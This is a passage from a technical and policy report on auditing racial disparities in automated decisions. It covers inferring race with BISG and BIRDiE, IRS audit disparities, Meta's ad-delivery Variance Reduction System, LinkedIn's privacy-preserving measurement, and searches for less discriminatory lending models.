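
0.0625b + 0.9375w = 0.5906.

The solution is b = 45% and w = 60%, which gives the correct ratio of 0.75. The regression on probabilities does the same calculation in another form.

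In case 2, mislabelled applicants have different approval rates from others of their race. The right-hand sides of the equations become 0.4125 and 0.6094, and solving them gives approval rates of 34% and 63%, a ratio of 0.54. The weighted estimator gives 0.77, much closer to the true ratio of 0.75.

The records can't show which assumption holds, so the auditor has to consider how the decisions were made. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who reads job applications that don't state anyone's race. The manager may react to a name or an address but has no other information about race. Weighting is therefore reasonable if the proxy includes everything the manager saw.

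The same argument applies to a model. If the proxy includes all the model's inputs, people with the same proxy information get the same decision whatever their race, and weighting is correct. But a credit model's inputs typically include income and payment history. Estimating race from those as well requires a data set that records them along with race, and few lenders have one.

Assuming that approval is unrelated to the proxy is reasonable when the proxy is based only on names and the model never uses them. It is less reasonable for BISG, which also uses addresses, because income and credit history vary by neighbourhood.

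### BIRDiE: surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which drops the questionable part of this assumption by letting approval depend on location as well as race. It assumes only that surname is unrelated to approval among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Surname then acts as an instrument, a variable that carries information about the unobserved cause (here, race) and has no separate link to the outcome.

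Suppose 80% of applicants with one surname in a neighbourhood are Black, and the lender approves 48% of applicants with that surname. Of those with another surname, 20% are Black and the lender approves 57%. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and white applicants, the equations 0.8b + 0.2w = 0.48 and 0.2b + 0.8w = 0.57 give b = 45% and w = 60%. A real neighbourhood has many surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are more equations than unknowns. The auditor repeats the calculation in each neighbourhood and averages each group's rates, weighted by where its members live. Higher approval rates in richer areas don't bias this comparison, although they can easily produce the errors in case 2.

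Solving the equations directly can give impossible answers, such as a negative approval rate, when a neighbourhood has few applicants. BIRDiE keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can share information between neighbourhoods. It starts with provisional approval rates, uses each decision to revise that applicant's race probabilities, re-estimates the rates, and repeats until the rates stabilise. In case 1, a 75% probability that an applicant is Black falls to 69% if the applicant is approved and rises to 80% if the applicant is denied. Weighting by the revised probabilities gives the correct number of Black approvals, 900.

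McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race and party registration are both on record. They compared estimates of the gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters.

| Method | Estimated gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighted | 16.8 |
| Thresholded | 26.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.8 |

Across the party comparisons, BIRDiE reduced the error by up to 84% relative to standard BISG estimates, though here it still understated the gap by about 6 points. These estimates located people by county. When McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) used census blocks, which are far smaller, in an earlier version of the work, the weighted estimate was higher, at 24.1 points, while BIRDiE's was almost the same, at 48.5. More precise locations therefore don't remove the need to choose the right assumption. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez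 also found that BIRDiE performed best in a separate comparison of methods.

BIRDiE fails if surname affects the decision directly, for example because a loan officer reacts to names. It can also fail when a racial category is too broad. If a lender treats Indian and Vietnamese applicants differently, surnames will predict approval among Asian applicants. Like the simpler estimators, BIRDiE needs accurate race probabilities as input.

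As a partial check, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by origin. Voters' surname groups were still slightly related to their party after the model accounted for race and location, with most correlations around 0.01. When the researchers added the groups to the model, its estimates of party registration by race changed by an average of 1 percentage point and at most 3.6. An auditor can run the same check without knowing anyone's race, but it will miss any link between surname and outcome that the groups don't capture.

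### Racial disparities in tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so nobody could directly count how often it audits Black taxpayers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate from about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,000. They inferred race from first names, surnames and small census areas.

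The researchers expected both assumptions above to be wrong in the same direction. Compared with other taxpayers with similar names and addresses, Black taxpayers are probably less likely to be married, and the IRS has more reason to question unmarried people's claims for children. Among Black taxpayers, those with more distinctively Black names may have lower incomes, which can also make audits more likely. If both patterns raise audit rates, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

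To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both relationships had the expected sign and were statistically significant, and data from six other states gave similar results.

The weighted estimator put the IRS audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points, while the regression put the gap at 1.34 points. These estimates imply that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more often.

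Black taxpayers claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, more often than other taxpayers do, and the IRS audits claimants more often than non-claimants. But the IRS was also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit Black claimants as other claimants. In the researchers' main calculation, this difference among claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall racial gap in audit rates.

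Elzayn and colleagues doubt that disparate treatment explains the gap, because the IRS selects most of these audits automatically and without using race. They simulated other selection rules using nearly 72,000 randomly chosen audits. A rule targeting overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while a rule targeting the most unpaid tax of any kind selected them less often. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's decision to focus on overclaimed credits therefore explains much of the gap.

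The results for people who didn't claim the credit are less certain. The estimated gap was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but the check didn't confirm that both relationships had the same sign. In North Carolina, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so 0.18 isn't a safe upper limit. An auditor using this method needs to check the assumption for each subgroup, not just for the whole file.

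In September 2023, the IRS told the Senate Finance Committee that its continuing work had validated the general findings (IRS, 2023). It planned to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially, and it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. Its commissioner said that by May 2024 it had "dramatically" reduced those audits (ABC News, *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*).

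The agency's confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems, because its research also used inferred race (Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity, 2024). The matched voter records are better evidence. Elzayn and colleagues also cite an independent study that found the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

The same method gives a range of 0.75 to 0.88 in case 1 of the loan example and 0.54 to 0.77 in case 2. Both ranges include the true ratio of 0.75, but the lender could produce the same case 2 records while favouring Black applicants over White applicants with the same label. If it approved 43% of Black and 36% of White applicants labelled Black, and 65% of Black and 60.7% of White applicants labelled White, the true ratio would be 0.82, outside the range. Without evidence about the direction of both relationships, an auditor can't treat the two estimates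 as bounds.

### Changing the proxy instead of the estimator

Another way to stop location from biasing a regression is to leave it out of the proxy. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer do this for loan approvals in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. They estimate race from surnames alone and adjust the probabilities for income, because the racial mix of applicants varies with income. They then use ordinary regression or maximum likelihood, which finds the approval rates that make the observed decisions most probable.

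A simulation by Pace shows why location matters. When the simulated lender added a fee based on race, which is disparate treatment, a regression on BISG probabilities estimated the gap correctly. When the lender based the fee on neighbourhood income, the sort of neutral rule that a disparate impact audit is meant to examine, the estimate was clearly biased.

On 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the new method reduced the typical error in the Black–White impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The baseline was a weighted estimator that used standard census proportions, so the improvement reflects both a better estimator and better-matched probabilities. The test was also partly synthetic. Public mortgage data have no surnames, so the researchers probably generated them from race, in which case the surname assumption held by design.

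Dropping addresses also makes the estimate less precise. With a well-calibrated proxy, the standard error of the regression gap is roughly the standard error with known race divided by the correlation between the proxy and race. For surnames alone, that correlation was 0.40 in the CFPB's data, which would raise the standard error in the loan example from 1.2 to 3.1 points. For a lender with 1,000 applicants, the standard error would be almost 10 points, too large for the estimate to be much use.

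Weighting misestimates the disparity because BISG gives an approved applicant the same race probabilities as a denied applicant with the same name and address. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) add information to the proxy, including the decision itself. They learn the correction from an additional sample with known race, whereas BIRDiE relies on its surname assumption.

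One of their two methods estimates each area's racial mix separately for approved and denied people by combining the sample with census counts, then adds surname information as BISG does. The other method feeds an existing proxy's probabilities, the decision and other variables into a machine-learning model. The researchers report that both methods improved disparity estimates on home loan and voter data.

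The additional sample should come from the decisions under audit. The racial mix of approved and denied people depends on how the lender treated them, so a sample from another lender would carry that lender's disparity into the results.

### How hard labels spoil the interval

Converting probabilities to labels affects both the estimate and the uncertainty around it. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, studied regressions in which the probabilities are well calibrated and have no separate link to the outcome. In his main simulation, giving each person the most probable label made the 95% confidence interval 39% narrower, and the interval contained the true value only 1% of the time.

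For a biased estimate, the probability that a 95% interval contains the true value is approximately

Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν),

where ν is the bias divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. In case 1, the thresholded gap is 4.7 points too small and its standard error is about 1.25 points, so ν is 3.8. The interval would contain the true gap in only about 4% of samples. With 1,000 applications instead of 10,000, it would do so in about 78%. Extra data make the interval less reliable because they shrink it around the wrong answer.

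Kurbucz shows how to estimate this loss of coverage without knowing anyone's race, by comparing the label-based regression with one that uses the full probabilities. But the comparison is useful only if the regression on the full probabilities is correct. In case 2 it isn't, and the label-based gap happens to be closer to the truth.

With several racial groups, inferred labels can distort some comparisons much more than others, as Kurbucz also found in real data. This may soon matter for insurers. Xin and colleagues point to a draft Colorado testing framework and a New York insurance circular under which insurers might use inferred race.

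### What a small sample with known race adds

A few hundred truthful self-reports of race can be more useful than a better proxy. To estimate the Black approval rate, an auditor needs to know what share of approved applicants and what share of denied applicants are Black. A survey can measure both directly, and sampling each label separately makes the survey more efficient. The true figures for case 1 are as follows.

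| Group | Applicants | Black share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, labelled Black | 975 | 69.2% |
| Denied, labelled Black | 1,025 | 80.5% |
| Approved, labelled White | 4,725 | 4.8% |
| Denied, labelled White | 3,275 | 8.4% |

Multiplying each share by the size of its group gives the correct totals of 900 approved and 1,100 denied Black applicants. A survey would estimate the shares with some error. With 150 replies from each group, the 95% interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.64 to 0.89, compared with a range of 0.36 to 1.40 without the survey. A simple random sample of 600 replies, analysed without the proxy, would give about 0.61 to 0.93. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the survey replies, and the proxy mainly helps to decide whom to survey.

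This approach needs neither of the two assumptions, and it works even if the BISG probabilities are badly calibrated. But it requires Black and White people within each of the four groups to be equally likely to respond, so following up with people who don't reply may be a better use of money than writing to more people.

An auditor can also use a sample with known race to recalibrate the probabilities, or to check whether the true disparity lies between the weighted and regression estimates. The check needs many more people than recalibration does, because it depends on small differences in outcomes within narrow groups. Elzayn and colleagues had millions of matched records for it.

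### Putting label uncertainty into the interval

The usual confidence interval treats the race probabilities as exact. The dual bootstrap relaxes this assumption by randomly sampling, with replacement, from both the outcome records and the data used to build the proxy. The auditor does this many times, recalculating the probabilities and the gap each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

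In the tax study, the usual 95% interval for the weighted gap ran only from 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points, and the dual bootstrap widened it slightly. But the weighted and regression estimates differed by more than half a percentage point. In a large dataset, the choice of assumption can matter far more than the errors that either interval measures.

If an auditor has good reason to think that the two estimates bound the truth, the reported interval should extend from the lower limit of the smaller estimate to the upper limit of the larger one. In case 1, this widens the range from 0.75–0.88 to about 0.70–0.91, which still doesn't account for errors in the race probabilities.

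The weighted estimator's bias remains when an auditor tries to account for uncertain labels by drawing them at random many times from the BISG probabilities. Drawing them from BIRDiE's revised probabilities instead avoids this bias if the surname assumption holds.

### Choosing a method

An auditor can work through the options in this order:

1. Find out whether the law allows a survey of race. If it does, sample people by decision and proxy label, and use the survey as the main result if enough people respond.
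2. Calculate the bounds that need no assumption about the decisions. If they all lie on one side of the smallest gap that would matter, the auditor doesn't need a more precise figure.
3. List everything that the decision-maker or model could use. If the proxy includes all of it, use the weighted estimator. If surnames played no part and the racial categories aren't too broad, use BIRDiE. A surname-only regression is an option for a large file without usable addresses.
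4. If neither assumption is convincing, look for evidence about the direction of both errors. If they run the same way, report the range between the weighted and regression estimates, and repeat the check for every subgroup in the report.
5. If there is no such evidence, publish the wide bounds and describe the result as inconclusive.

Suppose the lender in the loan example offers personal loans, can't run a survey and has a model that doesn't use names. BIRDiE would then give the best main estimate, but the auditor should publish the bounds beside it. If the bounds run from 0.36 to 1.40, the finding of a disparity depends on the surname assumption, and the lender should have the chance to challenge it.

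## Measuring disparities on large platforms under privacy limits

An audit that infers race needs a file linking each person's name and address to a decision about them. A social network could build such a file for nearly all its American users, since BISG needs only a surname and a ZIP code. Meta and LinkedIn measure racial disparities this way without keeping a permanent list of each user's estimated race.

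*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) gives LinkedIn staff's reasons against keeping a list of members' inferred race. Somebody might work out an individual's race from published totals, or use the list to discriminate. Keeping the list could also create legal risks and lose members' trust, and many of the inferences would be wrong. Meta's user database contains neither self-reported nor inferred race, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a review of Meta's housing advertisements.

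Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, doubt that such guesses need much protection, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG for that person. But a ready-made list covering millions of people would be much easier to misuse. LinkedIn also has more sensitive data than these guesses, because about 6% of its American members have stated their race in a voluntary survey.

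### What differential privacy promises

Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect people. If a company reports 12 Black members in a group one day and 11 after a single person leaves, it has revealed that person's race. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that no single person's record has much effect on what anyone sees. Its guarantee is

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

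where M is the noisy calculation, x and x′ are any two data sets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. With ε at 0.1, changing one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

A common way to publish a count under this guarantee is to add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 here. In the loan example, an error of 14 approvals changes the White approval rate by 0.2 percentage points and the Black rate by 0.7. At the small lender with 80 White and 20 Black applicants, the same error changes the rates by 18 and 71 points. The noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts the smallest groups' rates the most.

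### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the algorithms used to select who saw housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta settled the same month. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta chose to extend the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover.

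An advertiser on Meta chooses a target audience, but an automated auction determines which members of it see the ad. The auction favours ads that a user seems likely to click on, so an ad can go mostly to one group even if the advertiser's targeting is neutral. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) repeatedly checks who has seen a housing ad so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for later viewers to bring the mix of viewers closer to that of the target audience.

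"Variance" has a special meaning in the settlement. For each ad it is

½ × Σ |eligible shareₖ − delivered shareₖ|,

where the sum covers the groups k. The delivered share is a group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times Meta displayed it. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ad impressions that people in the target audience received over the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but men get only 40% of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the audience.

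This measure can miss a severe disparity against a small group. If Black users have an eligible share of 10% and Meta shows them none of an ad's impressions, the variance can be as low as 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, although the impact ratio would be zero. The measure also takes the advertiser's audience as given. If a landlord advertises only in mostly White areas, the VRS's target audience will be mostly White too.

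"Coverage" is the percentage of housing ads with a variance no higher than a threshold, 5% or 10%, over four months. The settlement has separate coverage targets for sex and for estimated race. These are the results for May to August 2024, for ads with at least 300 impressions:

| | Coverage target | Meta's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
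| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, including the slightly higher ones for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Even so, about one ad in six had a variance above 10% by estimated race.

### What the reviewer checked

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated coverage from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same percentages. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals, because Guidehouse can't see the underlying records and doesn't place test ads.

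Guidehouse tested the method on invented users and ads. Meta assigns a user to a racial group when BISG gives that group a probability of at least 50%. This kind of thresholding can distort a gap in either direction. When Guidehouse raised the cut-off to 60%, coverage at the 10% threshold rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, while coverage at the 5% threshold fell from 54.1% to 52.2%. Part of the change may come from privacy noise, which only Meta's figures included.

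The firm accepted the 50% cut-off as industry best practice and cited the CFPB's 2014 report on BISG, although the bureau preferred using the probabilities directly. Comparing two cut-offs also can't show which is more accurate, because nobody knows the real users' race.

Meta adds noise to the counts of impressions by estimated race. To measure the effect, it processed Guidehouse's invented data 30 times. The variance averaged 6.37% with noise, compared with 6.41% without. But one ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07% across the runs, so whether it met both thresholds or neither depended on chance alone. The noise has little effect on coverage across thousands of ads, but it can make the figure for a single ad unreliable.

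Noise can also bias the measure. An ad that perfectly matches its audience has a variance of zero, so errors in the counts can only raise it. However, Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which can lower the variance of ads with few impressions. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta has not told the public or the reviewer its value of ε. Guidehouse writes that a January 2023 agreement with the Justice Department defines the privacy settings, so the reviewer may know the value.

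Some impressions have no estimated race, for example because Meta can't place the user in a ZIP code area. To account for this, Guidehouse assumed the worst case and counted every ad whose impression totals by sex and by race differed by more than 20% as a failure. Coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying ads and running each one twice, once without a label and once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Real housing ads can't run without the label, so the researchers used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for race and for sex with three audiences, making 36 pairs. Each ad had a $20 budget, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

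The audiences came from North Carolina voter files, which include self-reported race. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race, so the researchers chose only Black voters from some media markets and only White voters from the others. They could then tell a viewer's race from their location, without using BISG.

The VRS clearly reduced the variance by race, from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers used self-reported race, so the improvement can't be merely an effect of Meta's guessed labels. The variance by sex had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

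One step in this calculation is circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used the VRS, and those ads were bound to be close to their own average. The estimate still seems sound because it agrees with a separate check. Meta could match more of the White voters than the Black voters to accounts, leaving an audience that was about 43% Black, and the VRS ads averaged 42%.

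Despite this improvement, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paired ads went to separate audiences and so faced different competition from other advertisers. The campaigns also ran for only one day in one state, so they may not represent larger ones, especially as the VRS took a few hours to start working.

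The results for employment and credit were worse. The hair product ad went to an audience that was 60–65% Black without the VRS and 43–44% Black when labelled as housing. When the researchers labelled it as an employment or credit ad, the audience was still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad, repeated with three audiences for each label, but it suggests that Meta applies a weaker version of the system where no settlement sets targets. The paper contains no response from Meta.

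### LinkedIn's calculation between two teams

LinkedIn's system only measures disparities and does not adjust who sees what. It divides the data between two teams, so that neither sees a member's identity, estimated race and results together. Osoba and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The testing team, which works on responsible AI, randomly changes some of the survey answers, combines them with BISG probabilities and encrypts the table.
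2. Each team scrambles the member IDs with its own secret key, and then the other team scrambles them again. The order of the two steps doesn't affect the final code, so the teams can match their records without revealing their lists of members. They then delete the codes.
3. The product team supplies encrypted results from the model under test. The encryption lets the testing team multiply each result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, and add up the products, without reading the results.
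4. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

The system applies the weighted estimator from earlier to the model's results instead of loan approvals. Encryption protects the records but does not remove the estimator's bias. With the records from case 1 of the loan example, the system would report a gap of about 7 points instead of the true 15.

LinkedIn tested the encrypted calculation on 40,000 invented searches and recovered the correct answers to within 0.0003. But it had generated the race probabilities independently of the results, so the test could not detect the bias that arises when the two are related.

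Step 1 uses the local form of differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's answer before anyone combines the data. With six racial categories, LinkedIn keeps an answer with probability

e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> + 5),

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. LinkedIn uses an ε of 4.5, so it keeps 94.7% of the answers. That is weak protection by itself, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge, and they rely on the encryption and prompt deletion of records for most of the privacy.

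Even this small amount of noise can make a small group's labels unreliable. Suppose 10,000 people answer, of whom 7,000 are White and 100 are American Indian. About 95 of the 100 keep their answer, but about 104 other people receive the American Indian label by chance, so more than half of the people with that label are not American Indian. More than 99% of those labelled White are White. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct the totals, but the correction makes a small group's figures less precise.

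### What LinkedIn found, and the errors that remain

LinkedIn has published results for two systems. The first ranks members, and LinkedIn looked for cases in which a lower-ranked person turned out to be more relevant than the person just above. To have enough data, it combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. It found no significant sign that either group ranked too low. But combining groups can hide opposite errors, such as Black members ranking too low and Hispanic members too high.

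The second system recommends items to members, and LinkedIn compared the quality of its recommendations across six racial groups. The groups' confidence intervals all overlapped, which LinkedIn treats as showing no significant difference. But intervals can overlap even when an ordinary test would detect a gap. For two independent groups with equal standard errors, 95% intervals stop overlapping only when z reaches 2.77, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test. LinkedIn also doesn't report the figures for individual groups that readers would need to judge the size of any gap.

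Every group also scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues say this is probably because the measurement excludes members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws. The included groups may be comparable with each other but not representative of LinkedIn's users.

LinkedIn has not adjusted BISG to its own membership, and its confidence intervals ignore errors in the race probabilities. Members whose names and locations reveal little about race count almost equally in every group, which pulls the measured gaps towards zero. The ranking test also assumes that the races of adjacent people are unrelated, although a ranking may place similar people together.

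The size of these errors is hard to determine from the survey because respondents differ from other members. Among respondents, 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior jobs. LinkedIn estimated these shares at 23.3% and 21.9% for its wider American membership.

### What an outsider can verify

| | Meta | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated race | One label per user | Probabilities |
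| Value of ε | Not public | 4.5 |
| Published results | Coverage against fixed targets | Findings on two systems, without group figures |
| Outside checks | A reviewer paid by Meta, and researchers who bought ads | None described |

LinkedIn discloses more about its method than Meta does, but outsiders can test Meta's results more easily. They can read LinkedIn's formulas and privacy settings but have to trust that the company followed them, since both teams work for LinkedIn. Anyone can buy ads on Meta and see where they are delivered, and Imana and colleagues have published their data for others to check. They suggest that official reviewers also run test ads, which would show whether Meta's totals match what users see.

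### Better figures and better outcomes

Variance can fall without benefiting any user. Suppose half of an ad's eligible audience are women, and the ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, who each see it once. The variance is 10%. If Meta shows the ad to only 400 men instead, the variance drops to zero, but no additional women see the ad and 200 fewer men do.

The settlement's rules also allow the metrics to improve in other ways without ads being delivered more fairly. They count impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would be scored as perfectly balanced. Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, whatever its size. The 81% race target for larger ads would therefore allow Meta to leave out the largest 19%. Imana and colleagues calculated that doing so for a set of about 33,000 political ads would exclude 79% of all impressions. They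 have no evidence that Meta does this with housing ads, but its published coverage figures aren't enough to rule it out.

The loss of reach seems avoidable. The researchers also divided the $20 budget equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most tests, these campaigns reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. A landlord couldn't copy the method, because the settlement bars Meta from offering targeting options related to race or sex to housing advertisers. Meta could split the budgets itself using estimated race, but setting each group's spending explicitly by race may invite a claim of disparate treatment.

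Imana and colleagues recommend measuring the number of people reached in each group and setting separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns. Reviewers would also need cost data to tell whether an ad became more balanced by reaching more of one group or fewer of another. Meta does not currently give Guidehouse this data.

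## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A measured disparity doesn't show whether the lender could have avoided it. That question arises at the third stage of a disparate impact claim, when a challenger proposes a less discriminatory alternative. Before anyone sues, a developer can look for one by training other models and repeating the outcome audit on each.

### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

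Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces its model with one that uses slightly different inputs. The new model makes the same decision about 9,800 of the 10,000 applicants, but it approves 100 Black applicants whom the old one denied and denies 100 White applicants whom the old one approved. If the two sets of 100 people are equally likely to repay, the lender can expect as many defaults as before. The Black approval rate rises from 45% to 50%, the White rate falls from 60% to 58.75%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

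Ordinary training can produce changes like this by accident. Many training methods use random numbers, and developers make choices, such as how to fill in missing incomes, that have no single right answer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained standard models thousands of times on three public data sets. The racial gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. However, these models learned from samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, which would probably make their retrained models more alike.

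### The proposed duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate alternative with less disparate impact. They want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for such alternatives before deploying a model. Developers already compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so they could compare disparities at the same time. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the computing resources to search for an alternative.

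*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, finds some support in older cases. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer could prove business necessity only if no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described a separate third step, in which the challenger produces the alternative, and Congress adopted that structure for employment in 1991. No court had ruled on a duty to search for alternative algorithms when the proposal was written.

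A search may not find a large improvement. A model that is already very accurate has few mistakes to redistribute, and a developer can't know in advance which changes will help. A less discriminatory model can therefore exist but be too expensive to find.

### Cost, legal risk and accuracy

Sceptics object that a search has no natural end, because the next model might always be better. Regulators have also been inconsistent about how much a company must spend. According to Hays and colleagues, HUD said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

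The computing needed for a search is sometimes cheap. The same researchers trained about 4 million small models for an estimated $165. A lender's models are larger, and the estimate excludes the staff time needed to check and document a replacement.

Using race to develop a model may legally count as disparate treatment, even if the finished model never receives an applicant's race. The legal risk seems greatest when race directly affects the training calculation, and smaller when a developer uses it only to compare finished models. Many lenders avoid both uses.

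A search can also reduce accuracy, and the loss may fall mostly on the group the search is supposed to help. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, imagine a scoring tool that has no credit history for many members of one group. The tool approves these people by a weighted coin flip, which equalizes the two groups' approval rates. An audit of selection rates would find no disparity, even though creditworthy people in that group can be rejected by chance.

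Caro and Nelson propose limiting the gaps in approval rates and accuracy together. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, add that the focus on equal outcomes has held back useful innovations in machine learning and data. Both proposals require measuring accuracy among rejected applicants. Caro and Nelson suggest using repayment records from competing lenders or other loan products, or approving some applicants by lottery.

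### From dropping inputs to changing the objective

The simplest search is drop-one analysis, in which the developer retrains the model without each input in turn and checks the accuracy and disparity of each version. This is easy to explain to a regulator, but it can miss changes that require removing several inputs together. If the model uses both an applicant's postcode and the nearest branch, removing either may change little because the other carries nearly the same information. With 50 inputs, drop-one analysis tests 50 models, while testing every pair would require 1,225.

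In a broader search, the developer trains hundreds or thousands of candidate models with different inputs, settings or random seeds, keeps those whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best, and chooses the one with the smallest gap in outcomes between groups. Race is used only in the last step, which some lenders' lawyers find acceptable.

Developers can also add disparity to the training objective, so that training minimises

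prediction error + λ × |White approval rate − Black approval rate|.

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. This method searches directly for a smaller gap instead of relying on chance to find one, but it uses race throughout training. Most software also replaces the approval rates with smoother quantities that are easier to minimise. A search may fail because of this approximation, so a failed search can't show that no less discriminatory model exists.

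### Checking whether an alternative exists

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, avoid the approximation by counting every mistake exactly. Their method searches all linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total passes a cut-off. It solves

minimise disparity(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂.

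Here f is a candidate model. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of applicants denied among those who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share approved among those who would default. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the existing model's rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest increases the auditor will allow. Limiting both rates prevents an alternative from matching the existing model's accuracy by replacing errors that lose less money with errors that lose more.

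The software repeatedly rules out sets of models that can't beat the best one found so far. It then returns the best model, along with a lower limit on the disparity of any linear model. If the best model's disparity equals that limit, the search is complete. If the limit is close to the existing disparity, the auditor has shown that no linear model offers a meaningful improvement on these data, although a non-linear model or one with new inputs might.

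Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, covering three data sets, two types of existing model and three sets of lending conditions. They measured disparity as the gap in false negative rates between men and women or, in one data set, between people with thin and fuller credit files. Every audit found a model with a smaller gap on the data used for the search, and 15 of the 18 still had a smaller gap on separate test data. These are the results under standard conditions when the existing model was a logistic regression, a common type of linear model:

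| Data set | Gap on search data | Gap on test data | FPR on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data (10,459 people) | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit data (1,000 people) | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income data (32,561 people) | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

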